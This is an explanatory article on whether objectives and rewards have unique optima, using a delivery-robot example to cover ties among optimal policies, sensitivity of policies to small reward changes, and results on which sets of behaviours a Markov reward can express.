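# Multiple Optima: Whether an Objective Has One Best Solution, and What That Means for Specifying AI Behaviour

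## What does it mean for an objective to have an optimum?

Optimisation is the search for the best choice among many. A rule called an objective function gives every possible choice a score, and "best" means the highest or lowest score. Developers build most modern AI systems this way. They write down an objective, a computer adjusts the system until its score is good, and people then use the resulting system. Engineers often speak of "the optimum" of an objective, which implies that the objective alone determines the result.

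Suppose a delivery robot's score depends only on its arrival time. Two routes, one along a canal and one down the high street, each take 12 minutes, and no other route is faster. An engineer who asks for "the optimal route" might mean either route, the set of both, or the 12-minute time, and optimisation theory has separate terms for a single best solution, the set of best solutions, and the best value.

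### Optimal value and optimal set

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, use "optimal value" for the best number the objective can reach. An optimum is a choice whose score equals the optimal value, and the optimal set collects all such choices. Suppose the robot has four routes:

| Route | Minutes to arrive |
|---|---|
| Canal path | 12 |
| High street | 12 |
| Station road | 13 |
| Ring road | 19 |

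The optimal value is 12. The optimal set is {canal path, high street}, whose two members tie, meaning they have exactly the same score. There can be only one optimal value, because one of any two different numbers is always smaller, but several routes can share it. Mathematicians write "min" and "max" for the optimal value, and "argmin" and "argmax" for the choice or choices that reach it. Changing the sign of every score turns a minimisation problem into an equivalent maximisation problem, and vice versa. Here, the smallest score, 12, would become the largest, −12.

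Station road misses the optimum by only a minute. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls a solution ε-optimal if it falls short of the optimal value by less than a chosen margin ε. With a margin of two minutes, three of the robot's four routes are ε-optimal.

An objective can also give every choice the same score, the opposite extreme from having a single best choice. Boyd and Vandenberghe use such an objective for problems where any solution that meets the constraints will do. They write the problem as "minimise 0", which makes every choice that meets the constraints optimal.

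### Global and local optima

The routes form a short list, and the robot's designer can compare them all. Most objectives in AI range over a continuum of choices, where a search can find a point that beats everything near it and still miss the best. One of Boyd and Vandenberghe's examples, the curve f(x) = x³ − 3x, has such a point. Here a low score is good:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
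| f(x) | −18 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 18 |

If x may take any value from −3 to 3, the lowest score is −18, at x = −3. That point is the global optimum, the best of all permitted choices. At x = 1 the score is −2, and a small step in either direction raises it, which is worse. For example, f(0.9) and f(1.1) are both about −1.97. So x = 1 is a local optimum, the best choice within some distance of itself. "Optimum" without an adjective normally means a global one.

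If we narrow the permitted range to the numbers from −2 to 2, the lowest score is −2, which the curve reaches at both x = −2 and x = 1. The formula hasn't changed, but x = 1, which used to fall 16 short of the best score, now ties for it. The optimal set therefore depends on the available choices as well as the rule that scores them. A search that ends at either of two tied optima has missed nothing that the objective measures, whereas one that ends at a merely local optimum has missed a better score.

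### When no optimum exists

An objective can also have no optimum. Suppose x in the same example can be any number. The score is −970 at x = −10 and close to minus a million at x = −100, and it keeps falling without limit as x decreases. No choice is best, although x = 1 is still a local optimum.

The function 1/x, for x greater than zero, has no minimum for a subtler reason. Its score is 1 at x = 1, 0.01 at x = 100 and 0.0001 at x = 10,000, so it gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. Boyd and Vandenberghe give it an optimal value of 0 but no optimal point, because they define the optimal value as the largest number that no score falls below, whether or not any choice attains it. The lecture notes *Convex Sets* warn that a problem may have no optimal solution or more than one.

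The extreme value theorem, a standard result in calculus, guarantees that a continuous function on a non-empty, closed and bounded set has both a maximum and a minimum. "Continuous" means that the score never jumps. "Bounded" means that the choices do not extend to infinity, as they do in both failures above. "Closed" means that the set includes its own edges. The numbers strictly below 1 do not form a closed set, and they have no largest member, since 0.99 is larger than 0.9, 0.999 is larger than 0.99, and so on. A finite list, such as the robot's four routes, always contains a best entry. The theorem guarantees at least one optimum but does not limit how many there are. Guaranteeing exactly one requires further conditions on the function and the set of choices.

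### Policies, rewards and returns

Choosing a route is a single decision, but a robot on the road makes many, and each one changes what it can do next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour. Its standard account of such sequences of decisions is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each step the learner, called the agent, is in a state, meaning its present situation. It takes an action, receives a single number called the reward, and moves to a new state. For the robot, the state might be a street corner, the action a turn, and the reward −1 for every minute on the road.

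A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected return, which is the return averaged over chance. With a reward of −1 per minute, the canal path and the high street each have a return of −12 and the ring road has a return of −19, which gives the same ranking as the first table.

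Tasks that never end would let the total grow without limit, so designers usually discount later rewards. They pick a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 and define the return as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before. Arriving at the 12th step is then worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and arriving at the 19th about 0.15. The faster routes win again, and the two fastest still tie.

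Without the discount, this last reward gives each of the four routes a return of exactly 1, because each ends in a delivery. An afternoon of wandering that ends at the right door also has a return of 1. Sutton and Barto set a version of this problem as an exercise. A designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot isn't getting better at escaping. Every policy that eventually escapes earns the same return, so the designer hasn't told the robot to escape quickly. A reward of −1 for each step in the maze, which Sutton and Barto describe as common practice, favours faster escapes.

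An optimal policy is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Sutton and Barto state that at least one optimal policy exists in problems with finitely many states, actions and rewards. There may be several, and all of them have the same expected return from any state. They illustrate this with a 25-cell grid and a discount factor γ of 0.9. Cell A gives a reward of 10 and sends the agent to the bottom of its column. From the lower left corner, the cells to the north and east are each four moves from A and have a value of 16.0. North and east are therefore equally good first moves, and five shortest paths lead from the corner to A.

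Because a policy may use probabilities, even one tie for the best action produces infinitely many optimal policies. The delivery robot can take the canal path always, never, or on 37 per cent of its trips, and its expected arrival time is 12 minutes in every case. Leike proves results for a much wider class of environments and needs stronger assumptions to guarantee that an optimal policy exists: bounded rewards, finitely many possible actions and observations, and discount weights with a finite sum. He writes that the choice between tied actions "is irrelevant and can be arbitrary". This is true of the return by definition, but arrival time does not measure any effect the robot's choice may have on the anglers on the canal path.

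Leike's definition requires an optimal policy to do as well as possible after every history, including histories the policy would never bring about. A weaker requirement is that the policy earn the best return from its starting point. Under that requirement, if the robot starts at the depot and never goes near the ring road, its policy for the ring road doesn't affect the score and could be anything.

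### Three meanings of "objective"

People may use "the objective of an AI system" to mean the reward, the training loss or a written specification. These score different things, so a claim about the optima of one does not carry over to the others.

The reward scores behaviour. The choices it ranks, by way of the return, are policies, and the examples above all concern it.

The training loss measures a model's errors on a fixed collection of data. The choices here are settings of the model's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A large network has billions of them. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's general form, the objective is the prediction error on observed data plus a penalty for complexity. If the delivery robot uses a network to judge from a camera image whether the pavement is clear, the training loss might be the share of labelled images the network gets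 wrong.

Two objectives for the same network can have different optima. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from answers that a program can check, trains a model to carry out a chain of operations. The reward is 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise, so a chain with two errors that cancel gets the same reward as a faultless one. For comparison, the study also uses a supervised loss, which penalizes both errors because it corrects the model at each step while supplying the right results of the earlier steps.

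In practice, a reward also becomes a function of parameters. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes the usual method, policy gradients, in which a network computes the policy and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Two different parameter settings can compute the same policy, which adds another source of ties, but these ties don't affect what the robot does.

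A written specification states in words what a system should do, such as deliver parcels promptly, keep to public paths and give way to pedestrians. Someone has to translate it into a numerical reward or loss before a computer can optimise it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) models a similar gap between a designer, who has preferences over what happens, and an agent, which receives only the signal that the designer sends. The designer may also observe more than the agent does. The paper examines the hypothesis that rewards can express any goal, which it interprets strictly to mean that the reward must rank any two policies in the same order as the designer does. If a delivery robot's two fastest routes take the same time and its owner prefers the one that avoids the canal path, a reward based only on arrival time fails this test, because it scores both routes equally.

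A reward can fail to capture what its designer wants in two ways. It may score good and bad behaviour equally, as the undiscounted maze reward does with quick and slow escapes, or it may score bad behaviour higher. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them even when doing so loses the game. More thorough optimisation makes the chess problem worse but doesn't break the tie in the maze.

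### Where the search stops

An optimum is the best solution according to an objective, but a system trained on that objective may not be the optimum. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* notes that most objectives in deep learning are too complicated to solve with a formula, so developers search numerically. The basic method is gradient descent, which measures the slope at the current point and takes a small step downhill. On the curve x³ − 3x, with x between −3 and 3, a search that starts at 0 moves right, because the curve slopes down in that direction, and settles at x = 1. A search that starts at −1.5 moves left and reaches the global optimum at x = −3. The lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* note that each move in gradient descent is the best one locally but may lead away from the global optimum.

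Developers also stop training early on purpose. They commonly hold back some of the training data as a validation set and end training when the error on that set stops improving, even if the training loss is still falling. The resulting model has not reached an optimum of the training loss.

Reinforcement learning agents also rarely learn an optimal policy in practice, according to Sutton and Barto. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving its equations exactly would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. TD-Gammon, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, nevertheless became exceptionally strong. Sutton and Barto add that it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions and still play this well, because those positions never come up against expert players.

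## When is there only one optimum?

A continuous score on a closed and bounded set of choices has at least one optimum. Mathematicians usually rule out a second by looking at the shapes of the score and the set.

Suppose a designer has to fix the delivery robot's cruising speed s, anywhere from 0 to 10 kilometres an hour. Slow trips annoy customers and fast ones drain the battery, so the designer settles on the score 10s − s². Speeds of 4 and 6 both score 24. Their midpoint, 5, scores 25, and no other speed does as well. A function with this shape is strictly concave, which means that between any two points on its graph the curve lies above the straight line joining them. At the midpoint of two different choices a and b, therefore,

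f((a + b)/2) > ½f(a) + ½f(b)

A set of choices is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. The speeds from 0 to 10 form a convex set, and so does a filled-in triangle. A ring is not convex, because a line across it passes through the hole.

A strictly concave objective on a convex set has at most one maximum. Suppose there were two, a and b, each with the optimal value v. Their midpoint is also a permitted choice, because the set is convex, and its value is more than ½v + ½v = v, because the function is strictly concave. But no permitted choice can have a value above the optimum, so there cannot be two maxima. Lecture notes from Princeton University (2018) give the same argument for minimising a strictly convex function.

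The proof does not show that an optimum exists. Davenport (2021), in lecture notes for a Georgia Tech course, gives the example of e^(−x), which is convex but, like 1/x, has no minimum.

The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, there may be one optimum or many. The curve x³ − 3x between −3 and 3 bends both ways, yet it has a single lowest point, at x = −3. The score −|x|, which might penalise a robot for parking far from its depot on a straight road, is made of two straight lines and so isn't strictly concave, but its only maximum is at zero.

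A strictly concave objective can still have more than one optimum if the set of available options isn't convex. If a company's profit from n robots is 5n − n², for example, the curve peaks at n = 2.5. But the company can only buy whole robots, and whole numbers don't form a convex set. Two robots and three robots both give a profit of 6, and the more profitable midpoint between them isn't available.

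### Where ties come from

Symmetry is one common source of ties. Suppose the robot has to cross a square with a round fountain in the middle, and its exit is directly opposite its entrance. Every path to the left of the fountain has a mirror image of the same length to the right, so there are two shortest paths. Averaging them would give a path through the fountain. Neural networks have a similar symmetry, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged.

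A symmetric problem can have a single optimum. If it meets the conditions of the proof above, its optimum must be its own mirror image, because otherwise the mirror image would be a second optimum.

Linear objectives are another source. Let x and y be the shares of the day that the robot spends in the north and south of the city, and suppose that it earns the same per hour in both. The problem is to

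maximise x + y, subject to x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The permitted choices form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No choice can score more than 1, because the constraint limits the same sum that the objective measures. Every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) scores exactly 1, so the robot can spend the whole day in the north, the whole day in the south, or divide it in any proportion. A linear function is concave only in the weak sense that its graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points. It never rises above that line either, so the midpoint of two optima scores the same as they do. For every concave objective on a convex set, if two choices are optimal, so is every choice on the line between them. The web page *Convex Functions* states the same fact for minimisation, that the optima of a convex problem form a convex set.

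Now suppose that the north pays 1 per cent more, so that the objective is 1.01x + y. On the edge, y equals 1 − x and the score is 1 + 0.01x, which is highest at x = 1. A weight slightly below 1 has the opposite effect:

| Weight on x | Optimal value | Optimal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | (0, 1) only |
| 1 | 1 | the whole edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | (1, 0) only |

Between the first row and the last, the optimal value rises by 0.01 and the robot's best plan changes from a full day in the south to a full day in the north. A robot that stayed in the south would lose about 1 per cent of its income.

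Suppose instead that parcels get harder to find the longer the robot stays in one district, so that the score is √x + √y. This objective is strictly concave, and its only optimum is an even split. If we raise the weight on √x to 1.01, the best share for the north rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

### The maximum theorem

The French mathematician Claude Berge proved the general result behind these examples, called the maximum theorem, in 1959. It concerns an objective that depends on both a choice and a parameter, such as the weight on x. If the objective is continuous in both, and the permitted choices form a closed and bounded set that stays fixed or varies continuously with the parameter, then the optimal value also varies continuously with the parameter.

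The optimal set has a weaker property, called upper hemicontinuity. If the parameter approaches a limit, and the optima along the way approach some choice, that choice is optimal at the limit. For example, as the weight on x falls from 1.01 towards 1, the optimum stays at (1, 0), which is still optimal when the weight is exactly 1. At that weight, the rest of the edge is optimal too, including its midpoint, although no weight just above or below 1 has an optimum near the midpoint.

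A small change in the objective can therefore shrink the optimal set abruptly, but it can't make a clearly inferior choice optimal. If there is exactly one optimum at every value of the parameter, the theorem implies that the optimum changes continuously with the parameter. Strict concavity makes the solution stable as well as unique. Economists use the theorem to study how a shopper's best basket of goods changes with prices. A shopper who can't tell two brands of coffee apart may switch entirely from one to the other when a price changes by a penny, although the change hardly affects how well off the shopper is.

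### One value function, many policies

In reinforcement learning the choices are policies, and the best return from each state plays the part of the optimal value. Write v*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

v*(s) = the maximum, over actions a, of [expected reward + γ × expected v* of the next state]

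Each state has one such equation. If the problem has finitely many states and actions and the discount rate γ is below 1, only one set of values solves all the equations. To see why, suppose two sets did, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. On the right-hand side, the values are multiplied by γ, so the two right-hand sides differ by at most γD. The values on the left-hand side equal the right-hand sides, so D is at most γD. Since γ is less than 1, D must be zero.

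No similar argument applies to policies. Let q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The actions with the highest q* in a state are called greedy, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks greedy actions.

A three-by-three grid is small enough to count everything. The robot starts in cell 1, in the top left corner, and has to reach cell 9, in the bottom right. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It gets a reward of 1 when it enters cell 9, which ends the trip, and nothing before that. With γ = 0.9, a cell that is d moves from the goal has a value of 0.9^(d−1):

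| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Cell 1: 0.729, right or down | Cell 2: 0.81, right or down | Cell 3: 0.9, down |
| Middle | Cell 4: 0.81, right or down | Cell 5: 0.9, right or down | Cell 6: 1, down |
| Bottom | Cell 7: 0.9, right | Cell 8: 1, right | Cell 9: goal |

Every shortest path consists of two moves right and two moves down, which can be ordered in six ways. Four cells (1, 2, 4 and 5) have two greedy actions each, and the other four have one. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given cell, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies are optimal. Because the choices in different cells are independent, the optimal set contains every combination of greedy actions. This limits which sets of policies can be the optimal set for some reward.

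### States the robot never reaches

There are more optimal policies than shortest paths because a policy also specifies actions for cells that the robot doesn't visit. Suppose the robot goes right twice and then down twice. It passes through cells 2, 3 and 6, but doesn't enter cell 4 or 5. Each of those two cells has two greedy actions, so four of the 16 policies produce this trip. An observer could not tell which of the four the robot was following, however many times it repeated the trip.

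All 16 policies are optimal from every cell, but many more qualify if we ask only for the best return from cell 1. Each shortest path fixes the action in four cells, including cell 1. The other four non-goal cells can have any of the four actions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 policies for each path and 1,536 across the six shortest paths. All of these policies have a return of 0.729 from cell 1, but some would leave the robot driving into a wall forever if someone moved it to certain cells off its path.

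A policy with the best possible return from the start must at least act optimally in every situation it can reach. Leike points out that near-optimality may not carry over even to these situations, because a policy that is ε-optimal at the start may stop being ε-optimal in situations it later reaches.

With discounting, a policy can earn a nearly optimal return and still behave very badly later on. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the return is rescaled to the same range. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99 per cent of the total weight. A policy can therefore match an optimal one for 44 steps, then behave as badly as the environment allows, and still fall short by less than 0.01. Rare events have a similar effect. If something happens on one trip in 200, behaviour after it can change the rescaled return by at most 0.005, however much the people involved care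 about it.

### Small errors in the reward

As with the 1.01 weight, a small change in reward leaves fewer optimal paths in the robot's grid. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.001 whenever the robot enters cell 5, in the centre. Four of the six shortest paths go through the centre, so they are no longer optimal. The other two run along the edges and still have a return of 0.729, so the optimal value from cell 1 doesn't change. If the designer adds 0.001 instead, the four central paths become the only optimal ones, and the optimal value rises to 0.7299.

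*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies Berge's theorem to this relationship between rewards and policies. It shows that if no reward changes by more than δ, then no q* value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9. Policies have no such bound, because when finitely many actions tie for best in some state, Xu shows how to construct an arbitrarily small change in the reward that makes any chosen one of them the only optimal action there.

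His proof adds a small amount ε to the q* value of the chosen action, tapering off around it, then uses the Bellman equation to find the reward function that would produce these new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Mixing the tied actions doesn't avoid the jump either. If a policy chooses equally among m tied actions, the change still moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half in a two-way tie.

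Xu mainly applies his jump theorems to language models, where many different answers may earn the same reward. But the theorems describe exact optima, so a model whose training stops well before the optimum might not jump when the reward changes slightly. He also proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy removes the jumps, but the bonus also makes behaviour more random.

Policies are more robust away from ties. The action gap of a state is the difference in q* between the best action and the next best. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that small perturbations of the optimal values can change the optimal action only in states with a small action gap. If every q* value moves by at most η, the best action can lose at most η and another action can gain at most η, so the best action stays best when the gap is more than 2η.

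In the grid, the smallest difference between a greedy action and a non-greedy one is 0.0729, in cell 1. Xu's bound then implies that reward errors below about 0.0036 can't lead an optimal robot away from the shortest paths, but much smaller errors can still determine which shortest path it takes.

### Ties under random rewards

If the smallest change in a reward can break a tie, exact ties should be rare among reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a precise version of this as a lemma in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use it to help prove their main result, that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

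The lemma concerns a policy's visit distribution, which lists how often the policy is expected to be in each state, with later visits discounted. When rewards depend only on the state, the expected return is the sum, over all states, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits. Two different visit distributions tie only if their sums are exactly equal.

In the grid, give every cell a reward of its own and write r₂ for the reward in cell 2, and so on. Compare the path along the top and right edges with the path along the left and bottom edges. Both start in cell 1 and arrive in cell 9 at the same time, so the rewards in those two cells cancel. With γ = 0.9, the paths tie only if

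r₂ + 0.9r₃ + 0.81r₆ = r₄ + 0.9r₇ + 0.81r₈

If we draw the first five rewards at random, exactly one value of the sixth satisfies the equation, and a draw from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on it. A reward function for this grid is a point in nine-dimensional space, and the reward functions that produce a given tie form a flat sheet with zero volume. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so there are finitely many sheets, and their combined volume is also zero. Turner and colleagues conclude that under any absolutely continuous distribution of rewards, two different visit distributions tie for the optimum with probability zero.

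This does not quite make the optimal policy unique. In cell 1, up and left both leave the robot where it is, so if a reward made staying there worthwhile, the two actions would tie whatever the exact reward values were. Policies that differ only in states they never reach also have the same visit distribution from the start. Requiring optimal behaviour from every state determines what the policy does in those states, except where two actions lead to the same place.

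*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) derives a related result from stability. It considers decision processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and calls such a process non-degenerate if some policy is optimal for it and for every sufficiently similar process. A non-degenerate process has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. If it had more, one arbitrarily small change could make one of them the only optimum, and another could do the same for a different one, so no single policy would be optimal for every sufficiently similar process.

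### Rewards that people write down

Turner's lemma holds for almost all reward functions, but it can still fail for most of the ones people use, because designers choose round numbers instead of drawing rewards from a continuous distribution. They write 1 for success and 0 for everything else, or −1 for each minute, and these numbers satisfy the equations for ties far more often than random decimals do. In the original grid, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₆, r₇ and r₈ are all zero, so both sides of the equation above are zero and the paths tie. Even if a coin toss set each of these six rewards to 0 or 1, the two edge paths would tie one time in eight. Far more options tie when developers give a language model a reward of 1 for any correct answer.

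A designer can break ties by adding a little random noise to every reward, but this doesn't express any preference among the tied solutions. In the grid, noise of up to a millionth per cell would, with probability one, leave the robot with exactly one optimal path. Which of the six paths that was would be random.

Rounding errors can have the same effect without anyone adding noise. In the gambler's problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, a gambler bets whole pounds on a coin that favours the house, and stops on reaching zero or £100. With £51, staking £1 and staking £49 offer the same chance of reaching £100, and many other amounts also have tied stakes. A program that changes its preferred stake only for an improvement of more than 10⁻⁸ finds one optimal policy. If the programmer removes that margin, the program produces a different policy, and if it then checks the stakes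 in reverse order, it produces a third, although the value function is the same each time.

Near-ties still occur when rewards really are continuous. Suppose n options have independent scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An exact tie for first place has probability zero, but the probability that the best two are within 0.01 of each other is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 2 per cent for two options, 63 per cent for a hundred, and more than 99.99 per cent for a thousand. The returns of different policies aren't independent, so the figures for a real problem would differ, but even the grid has 65,536 deterministic policies, and realistic problems have far more.

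Strict concavity doesn't prevent near-ties either. Under the robot's speed score, every speed from 4.9 to 5.1 scores within 0.01 of the best. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago explain that near-optimal solutions are useful because an exact optimum may not exist, and where it does, it may be harder to compute. The function e^(−x) has no minimum, but for every x above 4.61 its value is within 0.01 of zero, the limit it approaches as x grows. A developer who accepts any solution within such a margin has many to choose from, whether there is one exact optimum, several or none.

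### What "the system acts optimally" predicts

Someone who knows only that a system acts optimally can predict whatever all the optimal policies have in common. For example, the robot in the original grid will reach cell 9 in four moves, get a return of 0.729, and never go up or left. If it is optimal from every cell, it will also take a shortest path from any cell where someone places it.

Knowing that the robot's policy is optimal isn't enough to determine whether it will cross the centre of the grid, or how likely it is to do so. Four of the six shortest paths cross the centre, which might suggest a probability of two in three. But only eight of the 16 optimal deterministic policies take the robot through the centre, which suggests one in two. A robot that chooses right over down whenever both are optimal will never cross it. To choose between these answers, an observer has to know something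 about how the robot got its policy.

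## Can a reward make all and only the intended behaviours optimal?

Ties between optimal behaviours do no harm when the designer is equally happy with all of them. If the robot's owner would accept any of the six shortest paths across the grid, a reward of 1 on arrival is ideal, because it makes those six paths optimal and no others. For some other sets of acceptable behaviours, no reward makes every behaviour in the set optimal while excluding all others.

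Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied when a designer can find a reward that makes all and only the intended behaviours optimal. In their account, a designer first decides on the task and then writes a reward that leads a learning agent to perform it. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, in which case every other deterministic policy is unacceptable. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind.

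Abel and colleagues consider two standards for a reward. The exact standard requires all acceptable policies to have the same return from the starting state and every unacceptable policy to have a lower one. The looser standard lets acceptable policies differ in return, as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. This standard may be enough for a designer who expects training to stop a little short of the optimum, but a perfect optimiser would use only the acceptable policies with the highest return.

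### Two trips a day

Suppose the robot makes one trip every morning and one every afternoon, taking either the canal path (route 1) or the high street (route 2) each time. The anglers and the shopkeepers will each tolerate one visit a day. The designer therefore accepts "1 then 2" and "2 then 1", but not "1 then 1" or "2 then 2". Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". The robot's state records only whether it is morning or afternoon.

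Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for taking each route in the morning, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for the afternoon. The returns for the four possible days are

V(1,2) = a₁ + b₂

V(2,1) = a₂ + b₁

V(1,1) = a₁ + b₁

V(2,2) = a₂ + b₂

Whatever the rewards are, V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2), because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the two acceptable days are both optimal, with value v, then the left side is 2v. Neither unacceptable day can be worth more than v, so both must be worth exactly v for the right side to equal 2v. Any reward that makes both acceptable days optimal therefore makes both unacceptable days optimal too.

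The looser standard fails as well, because if two numbers are each larger than two others, the two pairs can't have the same sum. Discounting the afternoon or repeating the day forever doesn't change the argument. Abel and colleagues add that no reward can express this task, whatever the discount rate or the rules for moving between the two states.

The two standards give different answers if the designer objects only to "2 then 2". It is still impossible to meet the exact standard, because if three of the four plans have equal values, the fourth must have the same value too. But a reward of 1 for each canal trip and 0 for each high-street trip meets the looser standard, since "1 then 1" scores 2, the two mixed days score 1 and "2 then 2" scores 0. A robot that maximises this reward will take the canal path twice a day and never use the other two acceptable plans.

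### Allowed actions in each state

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if it can be defined by a list of allowed actions for each state. The set then contains every policy that takes only allowed actions, in any combination and with any probabilities, and no other policies.

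Given a list of allowed actions for each state, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes a policy optimal from every state exactly when it takes only allowed actions. Conversely, if the intended policies are exactly those optimal from every state under some reward, the greedy actions in each state form the list.

In the two-trip problem, the designer can allow route 1, route 2 or both in the morning, and likewise in the afternoon. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible optimal sets, out of 15 non-empty sets of daily plans. Four of the other six sets contain three plans each and meet only the looser standard. The last two fail both standards. They are the XOR set and its opposite, in which the robot must take the same route twice.

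Both papers discuss the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid. Four deterministic policies are acceptable: always up, always down, always left and always right. Each direction is correct in every cell under one of these policies, so the list has to allow all four directions everywhere. But then every policy is optimal, including one that wanders at random. The same problem affects any convention the robot may choose freely but must then follow, such as always keeping to the left of the pavement or always to the right.

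The condition also prevents a designer from requiring randomness. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If all three moves are optimal, then playing rock every time is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues give another case in which no reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. An acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, so both have the same return from the starting state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rejects the preference for one policy over the other, because both lead to identical events.

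### Testing a set of policies

Abel and colleagues also provide a procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visits, so the designer's requirements are linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve them.

The program requires the acceptable policies to tie, and each to beat its unacceptable neighbours by at least a margin ε, where a neighbour is a policy that differs in exactly one state. It then maximises ε. If the maximum is positive, the resulting reward works. Otherwise, no reward does. In the XOR case, "1 then 2" must beat "1 then 1", so b₂ ≥ b₁ + ε. But "2 then 1" must beat "2 then 2", so b₁ ≥ b₂ + ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

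The program can leave out more distant policies because a series of improvements, each in a single state, can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one. If the series starts from an unacceptable policy, it must pass through a neighbour of the acceptable set before entering the set. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which is already worse than the acceptable policies. In the three-by-three grid, each deterministic policy has only 8 × 3 = 24 neighbours out of 65,535 other policies.

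The test runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. However, the designer has to know how the environment works and list the acceptable policies, and the list may be very long. The rewards must also be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that when rewards have to come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1, a version of the problem in which the designer ranks pairs of policies is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method that always works.

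They used the test to estimate how many sets of policies a reward can express, drawing 200 random sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount rate of 0.95 and random transitions. Each set contained two policies by default. They varied six features of the environment or the set. In nearly all cases, some sets were impossible to express, and the exact standard ruled out more than the looser one.

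In the clearest trend, the expressible fraction fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another. To vary this difference, Abel and colleagues chose a policy at random and made copies of it, giving each state's action a set probability of being replaced with a randomly chosen one.

Skalse and Abate's condition explains this trend. If two policies differ in two states, any list that allows both also allows the two policies that mix their actions. A pair can therefore be an optimal set by itself only if its members differ in a single state. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs, of which only 324, or one in ten, differ in a single state. The proportion may change if some policies never visit some states.

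Designers don't choose acceptable policies at random, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often real tasks are impossible to express with a reward. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used. The number of acceptable policies is also a poor guide to whether a task can be expressed. "Take any shortest path from cell 1" covers 1,536 deterministic policies and is easy to express, whereas the XOR task covers two and is impossible to express.

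In another experiment, they computed a reward for a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, both chose an action that could not lead into it and relied on a slip to make progress. A standard learning algorithm trained on the computed reward soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

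### Giving the robot a memory

The XOR task becomes possible if the robot remembers its morning route. The state "afternoon" then splits into "afternoon after the canal path" and "afternoon after the high street", and the designer can give a reward of 0 for changing route and −1 for repeating it. Both acceptable days now score 0 and both unacceptable ones score −1. A robot that chooses its morning route by coin toss is also optimal, but it still takes the other route in the afternoon. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* mentions a follow-up paper by Abel and colleagues (2022) that resolves the XOR case by enlarging the state in this way.

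The impossibility result still holds for the original two states, so a designer has to decide what the state should contain before determining whether a reward can express the task. Adding memory can also greatly increase the number of states. To follow a rule about its last ten choices between two routes, the robot may need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of every original state. Abel and colleagues give this kind of growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on the whole history.

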